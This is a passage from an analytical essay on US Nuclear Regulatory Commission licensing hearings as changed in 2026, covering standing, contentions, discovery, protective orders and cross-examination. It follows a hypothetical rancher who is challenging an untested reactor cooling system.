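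Two other bodies have traditionally reviewed the staff's work. One is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Under the new rule on its work, the committee would review a renewal case like Oyster Creek only if the Commission chose to refer it. The committee has had nine members over the past year and could shrink to seven, which The Vanguard USA reports is the minimum under the rule. The expected savings are small, at about $390,000 a year. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, nonetheless supports the change, saying in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that it reflects the committee's mission.

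The other check was the mandatory, or "uncontested", hearing on every construction permit. Congress introduced this requirement in 1957 because it worried about the lack of openness at an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1962 Congress limited the requirement to construction permits. The NRC also applies it to early site permits and to combined licences, which authorise both building and operation. Licensing boards ran the early hearings, some of which lasted years, and the commissioners took over those on combined licences from 2010.

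The hearing was traditionally a "sufficiency review". After the staff finished, the board or the commissioners examined whether the staff's work was good enough to support the permit. Members of the public could read the documents but could not take part. According to Morgan Lewis, the recent permit for TerraPower's plant in Wyoming still went through a slimmed-down version of this process.

The NRC dismantled the sufficiency review in two steps in 2026. In April it issued the rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which took effect on 15 May. Until then, whoever presided over a mandatory hearing had to make specific environmental findings, including whether the staff's environmental review had been adequate. Those requirements dated from *Calvert Cliffs*, a 1971 case in which a court held that the agency could not leave environmental issues out of hearings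 that covered safety. The NRC now reads the case as requiring only that environmental and safety issues be treated equally. Because it had already deleted the matching list of safety findings in 2007, it concluded that it could delete the environmental list too.

The policy statement followed on 8 June. The mandatory hearing is now a public meeting near the proposed site, held about 30 days after the NRC accepts an application for review. The staff runs it with a facilitator, and no commissioner needs to attend. The staff and the company give presentations for up to an hour. The public then has up to three hours for questions and comments, with each speaker limited to five minutes at a time. People can send written comments for another two weeks. The staff must publish a summary that answers questions left open at the meeting, and the Commission expects the staff to use the comments in its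 review "as appropriate". ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reported that the change covers applications already under review.

The rancher can now ask a question in person, without a lawyer or filing a contention, while the staff can still act on the answer, but he loses the later check by someone other than the staff. Three Mile Island Alert correctly objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) that the new hearing takes place before the safety review exists and produces no findings.

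The NRC answers that the check has become unnecessary because a separate agency now promotes nuclear energy, the industry has 94 operating reactors, and the staff has decades of experience. The staff also consults the commissioners and the advisory committee about significant new designs. This argument is fairly persuasive for another reactor of a familiar type but less so for an untested one, because the policy statement describes the industry of 1957 as new and unproven, with many areas needing research, which also describes a first-of-a-kind cooling system today.

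Still, losing the sufficiency review matters less than it may seem, because in a two-step case the review took place at the construction stage, before the company had to demonstrate its new safety features. The old system had no mandatory hearing at the operating stage, when the company does have to demonstrate them. Some members of Congress would go further and abolish the mandatory hearing altogether.

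### Should the company have to persuade?

The usual argument for putting the burden on the company is that it creates the risk and holds the information. The second reason is stronger, mainly because of how the burden affects the company's incentives. The company decides whether to build a bigger rig, an expensive experiment that might reveal a stagnant layer. If a tie in the evidence produced a licence, the company would have little reason to pay for that experiment. It has a reason to do so when ties go against it. The rancher could not run the experiment even if he had the money, because he has neither the design nor the reactor.

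However, American law does not always put the burden of proof on the better-informed side. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, parents who challenged a school district's plan for their disabled child argued that the district should have to justify the plan because it knew far more than they did. The Supreme Court put the burden on the parents, as the side seeking relief. It reasoned that Congress had already dealt with the imbalance by giving parents access to school records and the right to an independent evaluation. The same reasoning would allow putting the burden on a neighbour who could see the company's data and have someone test them. But a right to records helps little if nobody has run the decisive experiment, as is often the case with an untested safety claim.

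One objection to placing the burden of proof on the company is that nobody can fully prove a system safe, since a critic can always name another fault and an official can always ask for another test. But the burden of persuasion doesn't require full proof. The company needs only a preponderance of the evidence, and the finding it must support is itself short of certainty. The objection is stronger when applied to vague standards, because a company that doesn't know how much evidence is enough may face endless demands for proof. The remedy is to define the claim and the required margin before testing starts. The NRC's refusal to put a number on reasonable assurance makes that harder for both companies and their opponents.

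The other objection is that delay also does harm. Keeping a reactor idle may leave a coal plant running, and people die from the smoke. Let p be the probability that the safety claim is true, L the expected harm from approving the reactor if the claim is false, and D the harm from holding it back if the claim is true. Approval does less expected harm than delay when (1 − p)L < pD, or equivalently when p > L/(L + D).

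As an invented example, suppose the coal plant kills five people a year and the missing test would take two years, so D is 10 deaths. If the cooling claim is false, suppose the reactor has a 1% chance over its lifetime of an accident that kills 2,000 people, so L is 20 deaths. Approval then makes sense once p passes 20/30, or about 67%. At 50% the NRC should wait for the test, and at 80% it should approve the reactor without it.

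The harm of delay is a good reason not to demand near-certainty. It favours approval when the evidence is evenly balanced only if D is larger than L, which can happen with a drug for a fatal disease but is harder to argue for a reactor whose failure could harm thousands of people. The calculation also doesn't change the incentive argument. Even if 67% is enough, somebody has to produce the evidence that raises p to 67%, and the company can do that more cheaply than anyone else.

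Officials may still err towards delay, because the public will blame them for an accident but hardly notice deaths from a coal plant that ran two years too long. Deadlines can help correct for this without shifting the burden of proof. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to finish the hearings on certain combined licences within two years of accepting the application, and the agency expects its new procedures to complete most contested hearings in about 11 to 13.5 months, according to National Law Review. If a company's evidence is still insufficient at the deadline, its application should be refused. Approving the reactor just because the deadline has arrived would in practice shift the burden to the neighbours, even though section 2.325 places it on the applicant.

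## Who may contest an application, and on what showing

A licensing board can hold a company to its burden of proof only if somebody brings it a dispute. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to grant a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding, and to admit that person as a party. But under the NRC's procedural rules, the person must first show that the licence could harm them, which lawyers call standing, and submit at least one admissible contention.

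### Standing

The NRC borrows its test for standing from the federal courts. A person who asks to intervene must face a definite injury that the licence could cause and that a ruling in their favour could prevent. The injury must also be of a kind the Act protects against, which includes a neighbour's possible exposure to radiation but not a customer's worry about higher electricity bills.

For a new power reactor, the NRC usually presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles has standing, so the rancher doesn't have to calculate his own radiation dose. He might have to explain more if the owner later asked for a minor change to the plant, because the presumption doesn't automatically cover minor changes. An organisation can rely on the standing of a single member who has authorised it to act for them.

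Becoming a party also matters if the dispute goes to court. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *NRC v. Texas*, a case about a private storage site for nuclear waste, that only parties to the NRC's proceeding may challenge the final licence. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*, some of the challengers had tried to join the proceeding and failed, while others had only commented on the environmental review and written to the commissioners. None of them could sue over the licence. A petitioner whom the NRC turns away can still ask a court to review that refusal. But if the rancher only speaks at the public meeting near the site, he cannot contest the licence in court.

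### Two drafts of one contention

Most petitioners who live near a proposed reactor can show standing. The contention is harder. Suppose the company with the pumpless reactor has applied for its operating licence, and the rancher writes this:

> The emergency cooling system has never been tested at full size. Nobody knows whether it will work, so the NRC should refuse the licence.

Every fact in this draft may be true, but a board would reject it. With his engineer's help, he could write a better one (the section number is invented, like the figures):

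> Section 15.6 of the safety analysis predicts a peak fuel temperature of 1,450 °C after a total loss of power. The prediction assumes that fluid will circulate in the full-size vessel as it did in a rig one-tenth as tall. In a published experiment, hot fluid settled in a stagnant layer and slowed the circulation. In the attached statement, a thermal engineer calculates a peak of 1,650 °C with such a layer, above the fuel's limit of 1,600 °C. The applicant therefore lacks the data that section 50.43(e) requires for checking its computer model.

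10 CFR 2.309(f)(1) lists the NRC's six requirements for a contention, including that the petitioner must state a specific issue of law or fact and briefly explain its basis. The first draft names no particular error, but the second identifies an assumption and explains why it may be false.

The issue must also be within the scope of the proceeding and material to a finding that the NRC has to make. The first draft has trouble meeting these requirements because it treats the lack of a full-size test as enough reason to refuse a licence. Section 50.43(e) lets a company rely on analysis and smaller tests instead, and a board normally cannot hear a challenge to the NRC's rules. The objection in the second draft is that the company has not met the rule, not that the rule is wrong. If the stagnant layer forms, the fuel may exceed its limit, so the issue is clearly material to whether the plant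 can run safely.

The remaining two requirements are that the petitioner state the facts or expert opinions he relies on, with references to his sources, and that he show a genuine dispute with the applicant. To show a dispute, he must cite the parts of the application he disagrees with and give his reasons. If he claims that something is missing, he must identify the omission and explain why the law requires the information. Boards reject even an expert's opinion if it calls an analysis "inadequate" without explaining why.

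At this point the board is supposed to decide only whether there is a real dispute worth hearing, not whether the layer will form. In practice the two questions overlap, because the board has to judge whether an expert's reasoning is substantial or speculative, and that is partly a judgement about the merits. In the Texas case, the board rejected as speculation the argument that the fuel tests would finish too late.

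The second draft would need changing if the company were applying only for a construction permit. Section 50.43(e) does not apply at that stage, so the rancher would have to argue that the company's research programme leaves out the stagnant layer, or that the research cannot finish in time.

Under the final rule of November 2026, the petitioner must also identify the legal requirement behind the contention and indicate whether the contention is one of omission or of adequacy, as National Law Review explains. Identifying the legal requirement may be difficult for people without lawyers, who often know what worries them about a reactor better than they know which regulation covers it. They are still allowed to represent themselves and their organisations.

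### Missing analysis and inadequate analysis

A contention of omission is a claim that the application leaves out something the law requires. It is often the easier kind to write, because the petitioner can compare the application with the regulations and may not need an expert. The company can also defeat it easily by supplying the missing material, which makes the contention moot even if the new material is poor.

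A contention of adequacy is a claim that an analysis is present but wrong or insufficient. The rancher's second draft is one. The company cannot resolve it by adding a few pages on the same subject, but might by running new tests and changing its calculation.

At Oyster Creek, the New Jersey plant with the rusting drywell, an objection that something was missing turned into an objection that it was inadequate. The citizens' groups first objected that the owner's plan for the extra twenty years included no continuing ultrasonic measurements of the drywell's corroded lower shell. The owner then promised measurements, and in 2006 the board declared the objection moot. The board let the groups file again, and they argued that the promised measurements were too infrequent. That contention led to the two days of testimony in 2007.

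In Texas the application omitted the test schedule, and the company then added it. So a contention of omission can improve an application without producing a hearing. That may partly satisfy a neighbour who mainly wants the tests done, but he still has to read whatever the company adds and decide quickly whether to object again.

The new labelling requirement should make it clearer when a contention has become moot, but it could cause trouble for objections that are partly about an omission and partly about an inadequate analysis. For example, if the company's simulation ignores stagnant layers, a petitioner could argue either that the analysis omits a topic or that its treatment of circulation is inadequate. A careful petitioner would probably plead both.

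### How the threshold rose

Before 1989, a petitioner had to state the basis for each contention "with reasonable specificity", but did not have to describe supporting evidence. In a 1980 case about the proposed Allens Creek plant in Texas, an NRC appeal board admitted a contention that a farm growing marine plants for fuel would be a better alternative to the reactor. The board held that the petitioner did not have to show at the outset that the idea had merit. The company proposing the plant could ask for the contention to be dismissed later, once both sides had produced evidence.

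Four years later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., strengthened the right to a hearing in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984). The NRC required emergency exercises at new plants, in which the company and local officials rehearse their response to an accident. Exercises usually take place shortly before a plant opens, and the agency worried that hearings on the results would delay finished reactors, so it changed its rules to let boards authorise a licence without first considering the results.

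The court struck the change down because the NRC treated the exercises as relevant to whether a plant should get its licence, and section 189a therefore entitled intervenors to a hearing on them. The NRC argued that people could still ask it to reopen a closed hearing, but the court did not accept this discretionary option as a substitute for the right Congress had granted.

This decision matters for untested safety claims. Emergency exercises and many tests of a new cooling system need a nearly finished plant, so they happen late, and what they test exists mainly on paper until then. The NRC cannot exclude their results from hearings just because they arrive at an inconvenient time.

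In 1989 the NRC raised the threshold for contentions by requiring petitioners to provide facts or expert opinion and show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a material issue. The Commission later explained that boards had spent too long on contentions based on little more than speculation, and that some petitioners had copied theirs from cases about other reactors. It expected petitioners to produce whatever support they already had, but not to prove their case at the outset.

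The Union of Concerned Scientists returned to the same court to challenge the 1989 rule and lost in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1990). It argued that the rule could keep a material issue out of a hearing because petitioners had to find support before seeing the staff's safety and environmental reviews. The court held that section 189a lets the agency set a reasonable threshold. The rule the court struck down in 1984 had removed a subject from hearings for everyone, whereas the 1989 rule only required people to raise their objections early and with support. But the court reviewed the 1989 rule before the NRC had applied it to anyone, and it left room for a later challenge if the agency used the rule to exclude a material issue that nobody could have raised sooner.

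The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) moved the requirements to section 2.309 and extended them to less formal hearings, where petitioners had previously needed only to describe their areas of concern.

### Evidence before access to evidence

Critics mainly object that this threshold is circular. A petitioner needs evidence to get a contention admitted, but cannot demand the company's internal documents until the board has admitted one. A plaintiff in a civil case makes plausible allegations, then gets documents, and only later has to show a genuine dispute about the facts. The NRC requires something close to that later showing at the start.

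Defenders of the rule reply that a petitioner already has plenty of information. Most of an application is public, including the safety analysis and much of the staff's correspondence asking the company for more detail. If a petitioner needs sensitive material to write a contention, the agency can set up a procedure for getting access to it before admission, under section 2.307 of the rules in eCFR.

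This reply is convincing for contentions of omission, because anyone can see from a public application that it has no test schedule. It is weaker for contentions about the adequacy of a new technology. The public safety analysis may report a peak temperature of 1,450 °C without including the computer code, the raw measurements from the rig or the runs that went badly. The rancher's engineer could find the weak assumption only because someone else had already published an experiment on stagnant layers. For a truly new design there may be no such experiment, and the company may have the only relevant data, so the threshold is hardest to meet for the least tested safety claims.

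Petitioners are also limited by time and money. They have traditionally had 60 days from the hearing notice to file. The March 2026 proposal would keep that period for the most complex applications and shorten it for simpler ones, according to NRC slides. An expert has to read a long, technical application in that time, often for little or no pay, though it may have been public for some time before the notice.

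The reply also holds that weak contentions waste time. If the board had to hear the rancher's first draft, the company's engineers would have to prepare testimony on an objection that identifies no error. The staff would also have to spend days responding, when they might otherwise be checking the valves. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants the public to keep its chance to raise concerns, but wants boards to exclude matters that would not significantly improve the review.

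Some filter is clearly needed, and requiring petitioners to allege a specific error seems fair. The harder case is a petitioner who can identify an important untested assumption but has no data suggesting it is false. A better rule might treat that as enough when only the company holds the relevant data. The board could then order the company to release the data, and dismiss the contention if they supported the company. This would take more work than rejecting the contention immediately, but much less than a full hearing.

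### The 2026 timetable

The NRC kept its basic admission standard in November 2026 and focused its changes on speed. The final rule, published on 3 November at 91 FR 69446, applies to proceedings that the agency announces from 3 December and divides most contested cases into three tracks.

Standard proceedings, the most complex, generally cover construction permits, operating licences and combined licences for reactors whose designs the NRC has not already approved, so the pumpless reactor would be on this track. Focused proceedings cover licence renewals, most licence amendments and further reactors of a type that companies have already built and operated. Expedited proceedings are for narrow requests, such as a small increase in power that more accurate instruments make possible.

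News reports differ on the deadlines. The Vanguard USA gave 18, 12 and six months as the limits for hearings on the three tracks. But National Law Review, which cites the final rule page by page, describes 18 and 12 months as the usual schedules for reviewing the applications. The NRC expects the hearings themselves to take about 11 to 13.5 months on the two slower tracks and less than six on the expedited one.

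Boards also have shorter deadlines for ruling on hearing requests and contentions, and can extend them only in extraordinary circumstances. Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, told reporters that a hearing might start only a few weeks after a board admits a contention, according to The Vanguard USA. An intervenor therefore needs an expert ready to testify soon after the board's ruling. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* blog warns that the shorter deadlines will require more work early in a case.

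In March the NRC had wanted to move the argument even earlier by making the parties address the merits of a contention before the board decided whether to admit it. This would have made the circularity problem worse for petitioners, and some industry lawyers disliked it too. The law firm Pillsbury, which strongly supported many of the other changes, said applicants might not have time to prepare these responses. The NRC dropped the idea.

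The rule's treatment of late contentions is probably its most important part for untested technology. A petitioner who files a new contention after the initial deadline must show good cause, meaning he is acting promptly on information that is new and materially different from what was available before. The final rule adds a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", which the agency must put in the hearing notice. After that date, a contention that raises a new issue must also meet the standards for reopening a closed record, which require the petitioner to show that the issue is significant and that the new evidence would probably have changed the result.

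Suppose the completion date is twelve months after the notice, and the company builds a larger rig while the staff reviews its application. In month six, the company reports that a stagnant layer formed in some of the runs. The rancher can file a new contention if he acts promptly, and he needs to show only a genuine dispute. If the company instead reports the same results in month fourteen, he has to meet a much higher standard by showing that they would probably have led the board to a different decision.

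The March proposal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), explains that the reason for this is to let only critical issues delay a decision so late. The NRC planned schedules with room for two full rounds of hearings, one on the initial contentions and another on those that arose during the review. This gives petitioners a real opportunity if the company runs its tests early.

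The applicant controls when it runs its tests. It has good reasons to run them early, since the NRC staff also needs the results and a surprise could delay the licence. Still, late results now face less scrutiny from intervenors than early ones. The NRC could reduce this problem by moving the completion date whenever an applicant submits important test data late. Otherwise, an intervenor may well cite the 1984 decision to argue that the agency has again replaced a right to a hearing with a difficult request to reopen one.

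The tracks do not apply to the final hearing opportunity under a combined licence, shortly before a reactor starts up, for which Congress itself set a higher threshold. The petitioner must make an initial showing that the plant has failed, or will fail, to meet one of the acceptance criteria in its licence, and must explain how this would endanger the public. It is too late at this stage to object that the criteria are too weak.

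### Have hearings delayed licences?

The evidence that contested hearings delay reactors is weaker than the pressure for reform suggests. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission announcement reposted by Newsroom America, hearings often took years. In its March proposal, the commission added that its old, non-binding milestones were "sometimes substantially exceeded". It also found that following those milestones would usually mean missing the deadlines in the May 2025 executive order, which allows 18 months for a decision on a new reactor. This is good reason to expect hearings to conflict with the new deadlines, but it does not show how much sooner companies would have received their licences without them.

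The agency also estimated that the March proposal would save the public, industry and government a total of $51.7 million between 2026 and 2030, or $39.6 million when discounted at 7% a year. The estimate covered parts of the proposal that the NRC later dropped. The savings would be roughly $10 million a year across everyone involved, which is small compared with the cost of a single large reactor. Because the estimate is a forecast of savings, it provides little evidence about past delay.

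A long hearing delays a reactor only if everything else is ready before it ends. The NRC took almost four years to decide on Oyster Creek's renewal, but the plant lost no operating time because the decision came in April 2009, just before the old licence expired. A later decision would not necessarily have closed the plant, because federal law generally lets a plant that applies early enough keep running until the agency decides. In Texas, the board closed the contested case in June 2026, about four months before the staff completed its safety evaluation.

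The Vogtle expansion in Georgia is the most useful example for new reactors. In 2010 the board resolved the one contention it had admitted in the combined licence case, and the NRC issued the licences in 2012. The two reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, mostly because of problems with construction and contractors.

The Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire suggests the opposite. Its owners finished the first reactor in 1986 but did not get a full-power licence until March 1990, largely because of disputes over evacuation plans. Massachusetts, part of which lies within the emergency zone, had refused to join the planning. The hearings were part of those disputes, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the state's refusal.

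These cases cannot establish an average delay. Contested projects may differ from uncontested ones in other ways, and some companies may spend months strengthening an application because they expect a challenge. But the cases suggest that delay depends more on the order of events than on the number of objections. Under the old procedure, a hearing usually began only after the staff had finished their work, so even a short one could add time at the end.

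The 2026 rule largely removes that cause of delay. If hearings end no later than the staff review, as Pociask expects, weak contentions will still cost the parties money, but they will rarely postpone a licence. That weakens one of the main reasons for the strict 1989 threshold, which the NRC has nevertheless kept.

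## What documents and answers outsiders can obtain

The rancher needed only a published experiment and a calculation to show a genuine dispute about stagnant layers. To win the hearing, his engineer will want the raw measurements from the company's test rig, including those from runs that went badly. Outsiders can always read what the NRC publishes. Once the board admits a contention, the company must also disclose relevant material without being asked. Under some procedures, an intervenor can also send the company written questions, demand documents and question its witnesses before the hearing, which is called discovery by request.

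The NRC publishes its staff's finished reports as well as the public parts of the application. Anyone can also use the Freedom of Information Act to request records that the agency holds but has not published. Outsiders cannot use either route to get files that never left the company's office. NRC staff sometimes examine such files during an audit without taking copies, but this does not normally make the files public.

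### Formal and informal procedures

The NRC's formal procedure, Subpart G of its hearing rules, allows all three kinds of access. According to eCFR's *Rules for Formal Adjudications* (text as of July 2026), a party can demand documents, send written questions and ask to inspect property, which might include the rig. It can also take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before the hearing. The board can subpoena witnesses, but not the NRC's commissioners or staff.

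Under Subpart L, the informal procedure, "a party may not seek discovery from any other party" beyond the disclosures that the general hearing rules require, according to eCFR's *Simplified Hearing Procedures for NRC Adjudications*.

| | Formal (Subpart G) | Informal (Subpart L) |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Enforcement orders, new uranium enrichment plants, reactor disputes about eyewitnesses or motives | Most other licensing disputes, including most reactor disputes |
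| Documents the NRC publishes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure without a request | Yes | Yes |
| Written questions, document demands, depositions | Yes | No |

A reactor contention moves to Subpart G only if the board finds that it must resolve a dispute about a past event in which an eyewitness's credibility is likely to matter, or a question about the motive or intent of a party or eyewitness.

Suppose the company reports that a rig test ran without pumps, but a technician says she saw one running. That dispute could go to Subpart G because her credibility matters. If engineers instead disagree about whether hot fluid will stagnate in a vessel ten times as tall, the dispute is about physics and would normally stay in Subpart L. Most disputes about untested safety features are like the second, so intervenors usually have to argue them without being able to demand documents.

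Reactor hearings used to be more formal. The Atomic Energy Commission once believed that its governing statute required formal hearings in every case, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's March 2026 proposal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission no longer holds that view about reactors, and in 2004 it made the informal procedure the default for them. A federal appeals court upheld the change that year in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States*, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act does not entitle parties to discovery and accepting mandatory disclosure as a reasonable substitute.

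### What a party must disclose without a request

How well it works as a substitute depends on what the company must disclose. In Subpart L cases that the NRC announced before 3 December 2026, section 2.336 requires the company to make its disclosures within 30 days of the order granting the hearing. The company must name the experts it may rely on and provide the analyses behind their opinions. It must also supply or list all documents and data in its possession that are relevant to the admitted contentions, including those that hurt its case. The rancher has the same duty, so he could not hide a calculation by his own engineer that favoured the company.

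The duty covers only the admitted contentions, so the company would have to disclose the rig's temperature readings but not an internal report about cracked valves. The rancher might have written a second contention if he had seen that report.

Subpart G imposes a similar duty with a later deadline, 45 days after the order that follows the first prehearing conference. Each party other than the NRC staff must also identify people likely to have relevant information, so intervenors can learn whom to question. Experts must report their opinions, reasons and the data they considered, unless the case uses written testimony filed in advance.

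Parties must keep updating their disclosures after the first deadline. NRC (2012) changed the interval between updates from 14 days to a month. Under the current text of Subpart G, an update can omit anything from the two weeks before it is due, so a test report written 13 days before one update can wait until the next, when it is about six weeks old.

In Subpart L cases under the old rules, the NRC staff separately compile a hearing file within 30 days of the order admitting contentions. It contains the application, relevant correspondence with the company, and any environmental review or other NRC report on the proposal. Section 2.336 also used to require the staff to disclose every document supporting their review, but NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012) narrowed this to documents relevant to the admitted contentions.

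None of this obliges the company to produce evidence that does not exist. Even under Subpart G, outsiders can ask in writing what data and assumptions the company used, but they cannot require research beyond what it needs to support its own position, or ask why it did not rely on alternative data. The rancher could establish that nobody had tested the system above one-tenth scale, but he could not make the company build a bigger rig. He would have to argue that without a larger test the company has not met its burden of persuasion.

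### Withheld documents and protective orders

A company can withhold a document as privileged, for example because it contains confidential legal advice. Under Subpart G, it must disclose that it is withholding the document and describe it well enough for the other side to judge the claim. Material that a party prepared for the hearing is also protected, but an opponent can obtain it by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. The rancher might well meet that test if the company's lawyers had commissioned extra rig runs for the hearing, because he has no rig. The lawyers' opinions about the results would stay protected.

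A company that sends the NRC proprietary information, meaning commercially valuable material it wants to keep from competitors, can ask the agency to withhold that information from the public. The company normally supplies an edited version for publication. In an application for a new reactor, the edits may remove the test data and computer methods that a critic most needs to check.

A protective order can solve much of this problem by letting a party see a confidential document on conditions the board sets. Suppose a competitor could use the rig measurements to design a rival cooling system. The board can order the company to give the measurements to the rancher's engineer, who signs a promise to use them only in this case and to show them only to people the order covers.

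The engineer finds an unexplained warm band near the top of the vessel in three runs. The full testimony, with the temperatures, goes to the board and to the people covered by the order, while the public gets a version with the figures blacked out. If the parties need to discuss the figures at the hearing, the board can close that part to the public. After the case, the engineer returns or destroys the measurements.

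The board can then decide using the relevant numbers, and the competitor learns nothing. But the engineer cannot ask a colleague outside the case whether the warm band has an innocent explanation. If the order covers only experts and lawyers, the rancher cannot see the evidence himself before deciding whether to settle. Engineers working on similar reactors may also never learn about the problem. These are real drawbacks, but deciding the case without the measurements would be worse.

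Security-sensitive documents are harder to get. Some are Safeguards Information, a legal category that includes details such as how a plant defends itself against sabotage. Under Subpart G, a person who wants to read this information must have a "need to know" and must normally give fingerprints for an FBI criminal records check and pass a background check for trustworthiness. Someone who fails the background check can ask the chief judge of the licensing board panel for a review.

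Critics may not get even this conditional access. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing for a citizens' group that wanted to argue about sensitive information in a dispute over a possible terrorist attack on a spent fuel store at Diablo Canyon in California. An argument about natural circulation would seldom need sensitive information, unless the company also claimed that the cooling system could survive sabotage.

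### What changed in November 2026

Under the new rules, the staff no longer have to compile a hearing file. Other participants no longer have to disclose nonpublic drafts and "certain internal communications", according to National Law Review, which describes these exclusions as already common practice. Parties often agreed among themselves to leave out drafts, but an intervenor who suspected that the drafts mattered could refuse. The final rule removes that option, so it changes more than National Law Review's description suggests.

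In its March proposal, the agency justified a lighter discovery burden by citing "the greater availability of information due to technological developments". That is a good reason to end the hearing file, because most of the file was already public and the old rule let the staff point to documents on the NRC's website. But intervenors lose a convenient collection of the relevant papers, which may matter to a volunteer facing thousands of search results.

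The online availability of other documents is a poor reason to exclude a company's internal messages, because those were never online. The better argument is cost. A reactor project produces an enormous number of emails and drafts that lawyers have to check for privilege, and most of these documents repeat what the final versions say. An NRC page on the proposal listed lower discovery burdens "for all parties" among its aims, and a small citizens' group may be glad not to search its own email every month.

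Outsiders may also have too little time to analyse what they obtain, because hearings may now begin within weeks. If the hearing opened six weeks after the board admitted the contention, and the company took the first 30 days of those weeks to disclose its measurements, as the old rules allowed, the rancher's engineer would have 12 days to analyse them. To make the hearing useful, the board would have to order earlier disclosure or allow a later start.

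### A memo that never reached the NRC

Suppose a year before the company applied for its licence, one of its test engineers wrote a memo to her manager. She doubted a rig test result because two temperature sensors near the top of the vessel had probably read too low. If she was right, the rig itself may have had a stagnant layer. The manager disagreed, and the company reported the result without mentioning the memo or sending it to the NRC.

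The rancher will not find the memo online or get it through the Freedom of Information Act, since the government has no copy. The NRC's rules require the information in an application to be complete and accurate in all material respects. An applicant must also report information that it has identified as having significant implications for safety. But a manager who honestly thought the sensors were fine could conclude that there was nothing to report. The test engineer could take her doubts to the NRC, and federal law forbids the company from punishing her for it. She would still have to be willing to take the risk, and the rancher cannot make her do it.

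Under the old version of Subpart L, the company would have had to disclose the memo once the board admitted the contention about stagnant layers, because the memo was relevant to that contention. The company could have withheld the memo only if it had a valid claim of privilege, and an ordinary memo between an engineer and her manager is unlikely to qualify. The ban on discovery requests would not have mattered much, as long as the company searched its files honestly.

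The new rules make this much less certain. A finished memo is not a draft, but the company could argue that it is one of the internal communications the rule now excludes. If the board agreed, the rancher could not get the memo by requesting it, because Subpart L bars such requests. He might still get the raw sensor readings as test data, and his engineer might notice the problem in them. But faulty readings can look normal to someone who has never seen the rig.

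Subpart G would give him the best chance. He could demand all documents about the accuracy of the rig's sensors, and he could depose the test engineer and ask whether anyone had doubted the results. That question would cover even a problem she had only mentioned to her manager in a corridor. But to get his contention moved to Subpart G, he would have to persuade the board that it depended on an eyewitness's credibility or somebody's motives. The memo might help him by suggesting that the company had deliberately left out a doubt, but he would first need to know about the memo.

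So the document that would matter most to the rancher is not online, even if nearly everything else is. To fix this, the NRC could require companies to disclose any document in which an employee questions a test result that the application relies on, but let them leave out drafts and routine messages so that they don't have to search every email. Some companies might then discourage employees from putting their doubts in writing, so boards would also need the power to allow a short deposition of the person who ran the test, even in an informal case.

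## Cross-examination and the emergency cooling hearings of 1972–1973

The test engineer's doubts about her temperature sensors could still come out at the hearing if someone asked her about them. Cross-examination, in which an opposing party questions a witness live, was routine in contested reactor cases until 2004. Since then, the judges on the licensing board have asked most of the questions, and intervenors need the judges' permission to ask their own.

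A dispute in the early 1970s over emergency cooling in ordinary American reactors provides the best evidence of what the NRC gave up. Nobody had tested the cooling at full scale, and some government scientists doubted the calculations. Most of the public learned of those doubts only after critics of the reactors questioned the scientists at a hearing.

### What questioning can bring out

Suppose the company's thermal engineer files written testimony that the fuel will peak at 1,450 °C, and the rancher's engineer files a reply about stagnant layers. She can answer the reply in writing, with weeks to choose her words and lawyers to check them. At the hearing, the rancher's lawyer asks how her computer model treats the top of the vessel. She says the model treats it as one well-mixed region. He asks whether such a model could ever predict a stagnant layer, and she has to say no.

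Her testimony never mentioned this assumption, perhaps because nobody on the project recognized it as one. A written comment could have exposed it only if the critic already suspected it. A live questioner can uncover an assumption he didn't suspect at the start, because he can base each question on the previous answer.

The lawyer might then ask the witness who compared the model with the rig measurements. If a contractor did and she only read the summary, the comparison may still be sound. But the board now knows that she cannot vouch for it, and perhaps the board should hear from the contractor.

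Cross-examination can also reveal disagreement inside the regulator. The staff publishes one set of conclusions, even if its engineers disagreed about them. An engineer testifying under oath has to answer truthfully if asked whether any colleague disagreed. People rarely volunteer that information in a written comment on their own employer's position.

But even good questions cannot supply missing data, and they can make a careful expert who keeps adding qualifications look less reliable than a confident one. This risk is smaller with technical judges than with a jury, but it still exists.

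### An accident that nobody could stage

Most American reactors use ordinary water to carry heat out of the core. In the most common type, the water is above 300 °C and stays liquid only because it is under about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If one of the main pipes breaks, the pressure collapses, and most of the water boils into steam and escapes within about half a minute. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident.

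The chain reaction stops, because it needs the water to slow its neutrons, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay. A reactor that normally makes 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes about 200 megawatts just after it shuts down. That is enough to boil away about 90 kilograms of water every second.

The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. As the tubes approach 1,200 °C, the metal reacts quickly with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat, and it leaves the tubes so brittle that cold water arriving late can shatter them. The emergency core cooling system therefore has to get water back into the vessel within a minute or two.

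In the early 1960s the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), could treat the containment building as the final barrier if the cooling failed. Reactors then grew much larger, and in 1967 an AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory recognised that a molten core in one of the new plants might break through the containment. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

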